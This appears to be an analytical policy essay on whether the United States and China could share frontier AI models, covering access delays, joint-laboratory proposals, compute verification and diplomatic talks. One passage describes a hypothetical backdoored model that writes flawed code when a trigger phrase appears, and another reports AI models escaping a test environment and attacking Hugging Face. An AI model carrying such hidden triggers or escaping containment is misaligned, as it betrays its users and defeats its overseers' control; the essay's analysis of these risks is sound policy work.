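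Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to who gets a model first. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it. Chips improve too, and a state with an old model can still run it on new chips. Multiplying the disadvantage of delay by the gap in computing power would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

The measure leaves out the most serious harm from delay, since it compares prices only for work that both models can do. If the older model cannot find a certain kind of software flaw, spending more on it does not make up for the wait. If a ministry gets a better hacking model three months after its rival, the rival may already have stolen its files, whereas a hospital that waits three months for a better diagnostic model loses three months of better diagnoses.

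### Early use inside the laboratory

A developer uses its models before any customer does. If those models speed up AI research, the developer may already be building the next model when a foreign government receives the current one. Equal rights from the day of release would then start too late to give both states equal use.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively guessed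 that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests. The estimate dropped to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

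If METR's central figures are right, AI adds about 0.8 months of progress to every month that Anthropic's researchers work. Three months of private use would then put Anthropic 2.4 months further ahead of a rival with no AI help. Any real rival would have at least the previous model or an open-weight one, so the advantage of early use is how much more the new model adds to research than the old one. Nobody has publicly measured that difference.

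By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work, although AI had begun to automate parts of the process. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in its recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. The two statements may describe different periods, and AI can speed up several steps while people still limit the overall pace. Google also has a commercial reason to describe its new products as the result of a breakthrough.

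Staff impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* disputes a reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic and favours a figure of around 1.55, with low confidence. Epoch AI concluded in October that AI could not yet automate AI research. This evidence suggests that early use gives at least one laboratory a real but moderate advantage. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

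A laggard that wanted equal ability to do AI research would therefore have to ask for models as soon as the developer's own staff began to use them. The developer would have good reasons to refuse. The models might be unfinished or have untested safeguards, and sharing them would reveal what the laboratory was working on. Anthropic made METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other AI developers. Since Anthropic won't publish that evidence, it is unlikely to give the models themselves to a rival state.

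### Limited versions and dependence on the supplier

Even on the day of release, a state may get a more restricted version than its rival, as Anthropic's Fable customers do. Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme alongside its ordinary safeguards. A state on the ordinary tier might be able to write software and design medicines as well as the supplier can, but the model might refuse to look for flaws in the control systems of the state's own power grid. A contract promising "the same model" would have to specify the safeguards, speed, usage limits and tools that the model can operate.

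Under hosted access, the supplier also sees its rival's requests. Even if it promised never to read them, it would know when they arrived and how many there were, and a sudden surge from one ministry could be a useful warning. The recipient would not get the same information about the supplier's use of the model.

The supplier can also cut off the service, as Washington did to foreign customers in June 2026. This threat grows over time. A state that loses access in the first month might lose only a convenient tool, but after five years it might have built its tax office, hospitals and factories around the model and let the staff who knew the old methods leave. The supplier could also apply pressure without ending access completely, by slowing the service during a trade dispute and blaming a technical fault.

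Holding the weights would remove some of these inequalities and leave others:

| Source of inequality | Would holding the weights remove it? |
|---|---|
| The recipient has fewer chips | No, and the recipient must now run the model on them |
| The model arrives late | No |
| The supplier has stronger unreleased models | No |
| Safeguards block some uses | Mostly, because the recipient can remove them |
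| The supplier sees the recipient's requests | Yes, if the recipient uses its own computers |
| The supplier can end access | Yes for this version, but not for later ones |
| The model may contain hidden behaviour | No, though the recipient can study the model for longer |

Removing safeguards restores access only to abilities the model already has. If the supplier left virology out of the training data, the recipient would have to train the model on virology.

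Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A supplier could train a model that usually writes sound code but inserts a subtle flaw whenever a request mentions a particular missile system. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that trigger. Running the model on computers with no outside connection would stop it from sending secrets to the supplier, but not from writing flawed code that engineers might copy into other systems. Hosted access carries the same danger, and the supplier can also change a hosted model without telling anyone.

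A laggard might therefore want the weights for defence and intelligence, and hosted access for the much larger volume of ordinary work. The leader would then give up most of its control over military use but keep control over civilian use, the opposite of what it would prefer.

### What each state can do with the same model

Two states with identical access can still gain very different amounts of power from it. In a cyberattack, for example, a tool that finds software flaws helps more against an opponent whose software has many flaws and who repairs them slowly.

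In a hypothetical case, State A's networks contain 1,000 unknown flaws and State B's contain 2,000. A new model finds half of the flaws in any network, and the same ones whoever uses it. State A repairs 80 percent of the flaws found in its networks before anyone can exploit them, while State B repairs 40 percent.

| Who has the model | Flaws that B can use against A | Flaws that A can use against B |
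|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 600 |

When both have the model, B is six times as exposed as A. B is still much safer than when only A had it, so it has good reason to want access even on terms that leave it at a disadvantage. A loses 400 ways to attack and becomes open to 100 attacks, so it would want something in return. B could bring its exposure down to A's level by repairing 90 percent of its flaws, but it would need more and better engineers to do that, rather than more access to the model.

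The example treats the two networks as separate, although real networks share much of their software and the fixes for it. Neither government knows how many flaws are in the other's network, or even in its own, so they could not negotiate an exact balance.

The economic effects also depend on the user. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in a 2024 book on technology and great powers that countries gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook other countries in productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, which a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers made possible.

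On Ding's account, a shared model would only start a long contest over adoption. He has also argued that China is better at developing new technologies than at spreading them through ordinary businesses. If so, equal access would favour the United States. But that pattern could change, because AI models can write software and train staff, which may make them easier to adopt than machine tools were.

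Organisations still need people who can check and adapt a model's work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. A company with skilled staff can correct a model's mistakes and still save time, while one without them may not notice the errors. Organisations also need to connect a model to their own records, so a hospital can use it on every patient only if it has good digital records.

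Sales roughly indicate how widely AI has been adopted. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The revenue gap probably exaggerates the difference in use, since many Chinese models are free to download and the American companies sell to much of the world.

Equal rights and equal effect can therefore conflict. If B has weaker networks and fewer engineers, it would need better access than A to gain as much. A leading state that was reluctant to share its model at all would be unlikely to accept worse access than its rival. The balance would also change every year as each side trained staff and repaired its systems. Governments can realistically negotiate over rights and perhaps computing power, and each would then have to judge whether the result left it safe.

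### How close is close enough?

A rough balance may be enough to prevent war. In the earlier bargaining example, the laggard was willing to wait as long as its later chance of winning stayed above about 42 percent, and nuclear weapons would lower that threshold.

For many uses, a state also needs enough AI, not as much as its rival has. Epoch AI estimates that the chips now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A tenth of that capacity would still support more than 16 million agents, enough to check a great deal of Chinese software for flaws. Each added copy would probably find fewer new flaws, because the early ones find the easiest. If results grew with the square root of the number of copies, a sevenfold advantage in chips would produce only about 2.6 times the results.

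In ordinary use, people may barely notice the difference between American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI reports ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's scored 1,449, which under the usual formula for such ratings means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. The votes are weak evidence of how well the models can hack or do scientific research, but they suggest that a Chinese office worker was not much worse off than an American one.

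Small differences matter more when whoever succeeds first gets the whole benefit. An attacker who finds a flaw one day before the defender can steal a database, and fixing the flaw later won't recover it. A race to automate AI research could be similar, even if both states have the same model weights, because the leader could run seven times as many automated researchers as its rival.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a model's ability could be measured by a single number that doubled every year. If a state were three months behind, its rival's model would be about 1.2 times as able as its own. With the same delay, the rival's model would be twice as able if ability doubled every three months, and eight times as able if it doubled every month.

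METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which would mean that a three-month delay already puts a rival about as far behind as a six-month delay did before. A gap of that size is probably still tolerable between two nuclear powers with strong laboratories. But if ability doubled every month, a one-week delay would put a state about as far behind as a three-month delay does when ability doubles every year. The two governments would then have to exchange new models almost immediately, and the state with more chips would still improve them faster.

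## Could each side know that the other was sharing its best model?

If the United States and China agreed to exchange new models as soon as they finished them, either could hand over a good model and keep a better one in a data centre that the other had never seen. The recipient could test the model it received, but the tests would not show whether a better one existed. Leading laboratories already hold stronger models than they release, so a government that wanted to cheat would have something to withhold from the first day.

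In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib treat this uncertainty as the main obstacle to sharing. They reject an agreement modeled on nuclear disarmament because both countries would lose the cures, inventions and wealth they expect from AI. The leading country could instead let its rival catch up at any moment by handing over a copy of its model, but they say neither country could trust a bare promise to share. They therefore want the two countries to build the world's best model together, so that neither has a better one to hide.

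### A joint laboratory

Their laboratory would have four main features:

- It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country. Their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek".
- Both governments would channel their AI investment into it and help it gather the world's largest stock of computing power.
- It would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.
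- The two countries would split inference compute roughly equally.

The scheme works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of its competitors, and it doesn't forbid them from competing. An OpenAI-DeepSeek merger would leave out Anthropic and Moonshot, two of its strongest competitors. High pay and government money might draw researchers away from such companies, but private investors could pay them to stay. The two governments could also limit how much computing power national laboratories use. But each would then have to check that the other was enforcing the limit, and the joint laboratory was supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

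A joint laboratory would still make cheating harder. If states only exchanged models, one could cheat by withholding a finished model. With a joint laboratory, it would need a second project, with its own chips and researchers, that could outperform the joint one even after the state had sent many of its best people there.

But joint government projects can be slow. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite ITER, a fusion project in which rival powers share the costs. It is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. If a joint AI laboratory fell behind similarly, each country would again have better models at home than the one it shared.

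Goldstein and Salib don't say where the chips would be or who would run them. Washington could switch them off if they were all in the United States, but if half were in China, Beijing could keep that half when the partnership ended. Spreading the training over both countries would not prevent this. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that developers can now train one model at several distant sites, but each site needs a full copy of it.

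Either country could therefore copy the work and leave OpenSeek. It would keep the weights, and its researchers would remember the methods, so it would lose only later versions. By contrast, a country that leaves the International Space Station cannot take the station home. Leaving OpenSeek would be most tempting just after a breakthrough, especially for the country with more chips outside the laboratory.

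The two national versions create another way to cheat, because further training can add abilities as well as change a model's style. A country could train its version to find software flaws and describe the work as adapting the model to national needs. It would not need a secret laboratory to build the hidden model. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, a tenth of its cap for training a new one, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). OpenSeek would need a similar cap, or each country would need the right to examine the other's version.

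### Objections and other plans

Most of the published objections concern joint AI work between rivals in general. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied cooperation on safety research, warn that it could advance dangerous abilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets, and let a partner plant a backdoor in shared systems. Training a frontier model together would increase all these risks. The researchers think rivals could more safely work together on verification methods.

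Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers because they want both countries to advance together. That works for AI methods, but it does not help with backdoors or with military secrets that come out when the partners test a model for dangerous abilities.

Specialists on relations with China tend to propose much less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would keep access to American models out of the talks and limit them to exchanging technical practices. Sheehan wants the two countries to work on safety in parallel rather than jointly. Other critics doubt Beijing's good faith and expect it to use any talks to complain about export controls, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. So far the two governments have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported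 in September in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November they agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Some other plans for a joint laboratory deal directly with national competitors by banning them. Scholefield and colleagues describe three, each of which would let only an international laboratory develop AI above a certain level:

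| Plan | Only the joint laboratory may build models above |
|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ training operations |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | 10²⁴ training operations |
| International joint AI lab (Cass-Beggs and others) | A "tolerable" level of risk |

A monopoly of this kind fails if a country with enough chips stays out, so these plans would have to admit China. They would also need much more verification than OpenSeek, because any large national project would be a violation. Under the plan for the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that OpenAI used only slightly less than that to train GPT-4. Such a laboratory would be safer than OpenSeek but could not promise its members the best AI that could be built.

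Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, then absorb the remaining national projects, and consider agreements with adversaries only in its last phase, so China would not be a founding member. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized economies that would exclude both leading powers. OpenAI has said it would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), but this would be a governance body rather than a laboratory. OpenSeek is unusual in making the main rival an equal partner from the start.

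### What each side could check

A state that wanted to hide a model could train it in a data centre that its partner knows about and lie about the work, or train it on chips that its partner has never found. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise their study around these two possibilities. No single check covers both well:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | State in 2026 |
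|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Missing chips, tampering, undeclared rooms | Sites that nobody declared | Techniques exist, but no agreement to use them |
| Counting chips | New chips that leave the factory and never reach a declared site | Chips already sold or smuggled | Rough public estimates, but no international register |
| Measuring energy use | Large hidden sites, or training disguised as ordinary use | Small or well-disguised sites with their own power | Satellites in use, other methods in research |
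| Checking training records | False accounts of how a declared model was made | Work on undeclared chips | Early pilots |
| Evaluating the shared model | A model weaker than its owner claims | Any better model kept elsewhere | In use, but unreliable |
| Interviews, inspectors and whistleblowers | Secrets that many employees know | A small, loyal team | Could start within about a year |

Evaluations are the easiest to arrange but reveal the least about a hidden model, because they only measure the model that is shared. Scholefield and colleagues also note that small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably.

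Inspectors could learn more by checking which model the supplier itself uses. They would take a random sample of its recorded requests and answers, run the same requests through the shared model on computers they trusted, and compare the answers. If the supplier had secretly used a better model, the answers should differ. Inspectors could check training similarly, by re-running short stretches of it and comparing the results with the supplier's records.

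These methods are at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a verification pilot the firm is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks. A real agreement might require millions of sensors, since Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurement could take one for every AI chip. They also expect that sensors outside the chips would still allow a small share of undeclared use.

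Power readings are a cruder check. They can help detect training because it draws power in a different pattern from ordinary use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the best disguise for a training run escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it needed 93 percent more computing power to produce an equally good model. A cheater would probably need plenty of spare chips to use it.

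Finding secret sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites have large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. But the two researchers think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state took care to hide it.

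Chip records don't rule out a site of that size. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is many times larger than the number of chips in the biggest site the two researchers think a state could hide. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

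Parshall suggests searching the electricity grid for hidden training runs. He calculates that training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to disguise such a load. A developer could split the work among hundreds of small sites, but even a site with 16 chips uses as much power as about twenty homes, day and night. When the Canadian utility BC Hydro searched for hidden loads of roughly that size, it cut electricity theft by illegal cannabis growers by more than 80 percent.

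Parshall's method suits a government looking for a secretive company. It is less useful against a government hiding its own project, because that government can control the electricity company's records or generate its own power, a possibility Parshall sets aside.

People may be the best source of warnings about a secret project. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Any of those contributors might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. But a secret project could use a small group and watch them closely, and AI is taking over more of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past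 secret weapons programmes, partly because it needs relatively few chips.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that the necessary tools were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November, American and Chinese researchers jointly compared verification methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and computing infrastructure, and found that they varied in maturity (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

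### How long a secret project would need

Whether a small hidden project matters depends on how quickly it could catch up. Suppose it has a tenth of the joint laboratory's training compute, and better methods make training three times as efficient each year. To match today's joint model, it must make up a tenfold shortage:

years needed = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1

Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of current gains in training efficiency, and Parshall uses it too. He assumes 1.5-fold under a treaty that restricted AI research, which would make the wait 5.7 years. If efficiency kept improving threefold and the secret project could also renew its chips at today's rate of improvement, 1.37-fold a year for the same money, the wait would be about 1.6 years. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled its pace. If training efficiency did the same, it would improve ninefold a year,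 and the wait would be about one year. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 13-fold a year, but that figure can't be used here because it measures the cost of using models rather than training them.

The joint laboratory would keep improving in the meantime. If the laboratory and the secret project used the same methods, the project would always be 2.1 years behind. To overtake the laboratory, the project would need methods more than ten times as efficient, and it would have to keep them secret while its government kept receiving everything the laboratory discovered.

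Stolen research could greatly shorten the wait. Suppose spies obtain unpublished methods a year ahead of those behind the current joint model, and training on the joint model's answers then cuts the computing power the secret project needs by another two-thirds. That cut is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that such training, known as distillation, can reduce the computing power needed several-fold.

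| What the secret project uses | Shortage left to make up | Time to match today's joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own improvements | 10-fold | 2.1 years |
| Stolen methods as well | 3.3-fold | 1.1 years |
| Stolen methods and copied answers | 1.1-fold | 5 weeks |
| The joint model's weights | None | No time at all |

The savings might overlap, so five weeks is probably too short. But in OpenSeek, both countries would have the weights and methods from the start, without having to steal them. A secret project could begin with the joint model and use all its computing power to improve it. The joint laboratory's larger stock of chips therefore protects it mainly against outsiders.

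A secret project with a tenth of the laboratory's computing power could also be small enough to hide. If the joint model took 10²⁸ operations to train, the secret project would need 10²⁷, which would take 20,000 H100s two years on Parshall's figures. A site with 100,000 H100s, at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, could do the same work in about five months.

### When inspection helps an attacker

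More intrusive inspections would make such a project harder to hide, but they could also help the inspecting state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented most arms control agreements. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking.

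In their model, a state that secretly arms pays a cost and has some chance of success in each period. If it fails, the other side may detect the attempt. Either success or detection ends the deal and the rewards that came with it. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the state complies if:

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance of success, d is the chance of detection after a failure, R is the reward for complying, G is the gain from success and c is the cost of trying. If, for illustration, s is 10 percent, R is 10, G is 50 and c is 1, the state complies only if d is at least 33 percent.

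Now suppose the deal is worth 20 to the inspecting state. Attacking would be worth 14 without inspections, plus 3 for every ten percentage points of detection, because inspectors see things that help an attacker. Once d rises above 20 percent, the inspecting state would rather attack. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, because d must be at least 33 percent for the deal to work. If inspections revealed only a third as much useful information, the limit would rise to 60 percent, and any level between 33 and 60 percent would work.

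Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

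The problem of verification also affected the nuclear test ban talks. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions in early 1963 differed only on the number of on-site inspections per year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests.

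An inspector in an AI data centre could learn where its power and cooling systems are weakest, which would help a state considering sabotage. Baker and colleagues think the danger of revealing locations is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a nuclear base risks nuclear retaliation, while a government might hope to damage a data centre without starting a war. But satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring their locations would reveal little.

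The models inside are more sensitive, so Baker and colleagues suggest sending them to a small group of computers that both sides have secured. These would run the agreed tests and release only a short result, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic, using security features built into chips. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of those features, and China would have particular reason to distrust ones designed by American companies.

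Such methods can reduce the exposure at declared data centres, but they can't help inspectors find a secret one. To find one, inspectors would need to enter factories, military bases or intelligence sites on suspicion, and a government might refuse even if it had no hidden AI. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can sometimes make arms control between adversaries possible.

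If inspectors did find a secret project, the other government would still have to act. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep agreements alive. A partner in OpenSeek could stop sharing new work, but it could not take back the weights and methods that the cheating state already had. By then, that state might also be using its hidden model to help build the next one.

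## What would Washington and Beijing demand of each other?

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI for the first time in more than two years. As far as the public record shows, neither government has offered the other its best models or formally asked for them. The unofficial request in Singapore in April is the closest either has come. Their likely demands in a sharing arrangement must therefore be inferred from what they have said about safety, chips and military use, and from how each behaves when it controls something the other wants.

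### What Beijing has asked for

China's most explicit terms came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account published conditions for the coming talks on 30 August. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The participating countries also had to decide jointly where genuine security threats ended and technological competition began.

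Equal rules would require less change from Beijing than from Washington. Since 2023 China has required companies to register most public AI services with a regulator and pass a security assessment, while American testing of models before release was still largely voluntary in the summer of 2026. The jointly drawn line would be a larger concession for Washington, which has defended both its chip restrictions and its June order on Anthropic's models as security measures. Drawing the line jointly would give Beijing a say in such decisions, which even American allies don't have.

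Officials met three weeks later, although Washington had not visibly satisfied either condition. Beijing may have meant the terms as an opening bid, or it may not have regarded the September talks as substantive. It could also drop the terms without explanation, because no ministry had signed them.

The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, took a friendlier line in a *Newsweek* interview at the end of September. According to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and said the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together. He also argued for open models, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them.

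Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His account supports the Chinese complaint about exclusion, since a defender needs a model that will do security work. It gives less support to Xie's claim that openness does not create insecurity, because an attacker can download the same model.

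Beijing is also gathering international support for this position. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology.

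Xi Jinping's own requests in Washington were more practical, and one of the main ones was looser American chip controls, Roytburg reports. Chips would let China train and run its own models without anyone's permission. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Beijing would rather wait for its own chips than depend on second-best ones that Washington can stop selling. It might well feel the same about a second-best model running on American computers.

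### What Washington has said it wants

President Trump has publicly ruled out most new rules for AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Two days later, just before his September summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi did not seem to agree. Hours after the post, standing next to Trump, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

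By November Trump was more open to joint safeguards but still described AI as a contest. At a press conference on 20 November, he said that the United States was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026) in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. If he believes this, he will count almost any Chinese gain from a shared model as an American loss.

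His officials' decisions on computing power fit that view. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, narrowing a route American rules had generally left open. Trump said he might sell China older chips and acknowledged that China would make its own if the United States refused. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

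Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Washington also wants Chinese companies to stop distilling American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the White House memo on AI theft among the quarrels surrounding Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological advantage. That is a fair reading of the American statements, and that position leaves little room for sharing the best models.

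### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous official talks on AI were in May 2024, under President Biden, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Xiao thought the new talks could help the two countries manage shared risks and avoid a crisis but could not end their strategic competition.

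The first session took place in September, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for such incidents and a further round of talks. ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

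The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them the AI Dialogue. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference is harmless here, but in a sharing agreement the two texts would have to give the same meaning to much harder terms, such as "the same model" and "military use".

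Public statements do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These points may still be undecided. The attack on Hugging Face shows why governments may hesitate to use the channel. A full warning would have described what OpenAI's models did and how they got out, which might have revealed abilities the company had not announced. A government that wants to protect its lead will be tempted to warn late or leave out details.

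In a speech on the 10th, Bessent set out the American agenda for November, which covered the exchange of methods but not access to models. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

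The promised November session of the dialogue may not have taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials by late that month. Nor have they published any testing methods they exchanged.

They also described the leaders' conversation differently. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimum safeguards but had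 not discussed what those would be.

Even in Bessent's version, the military understanding is vague. He spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions. An officer who approved a thousand targets at once would still be involved in the decision. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a major action, although cyberattacks are reportedly what Chinese officials fear most from Mythos.

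### If China closed its own best models

Beijing may soon have restrictions of its own to bargain with if it goes ahead with the plan that MacCarthy reported in July to close its most capable models. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any such rule either had not taken effect or did not cover that model.

As long as Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, China has little to offer in an exchange of models. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would lose 3 units of advantage by sharing its best model, and that the best Chinese model is worth 2 units to American users. Because Americans can already download the Chinese model, Beijing would have to offer other concessions worth at least 3 units. If China closed its models, Americans would lose those 2 units and an exchange would restore them, so further concessions worth 1 unit would be enough.

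American negotiators would notice that Beijing was demanding something in return for what it used to give away. They could also turn to American open-weight models. On the index that Raschka uses, the best of these was 84 days further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro, so American users who rely on open weights would lose about that much progress. The loss would be inconvenient but not severe, and it probably would not persuade Washington to part with Mythos.

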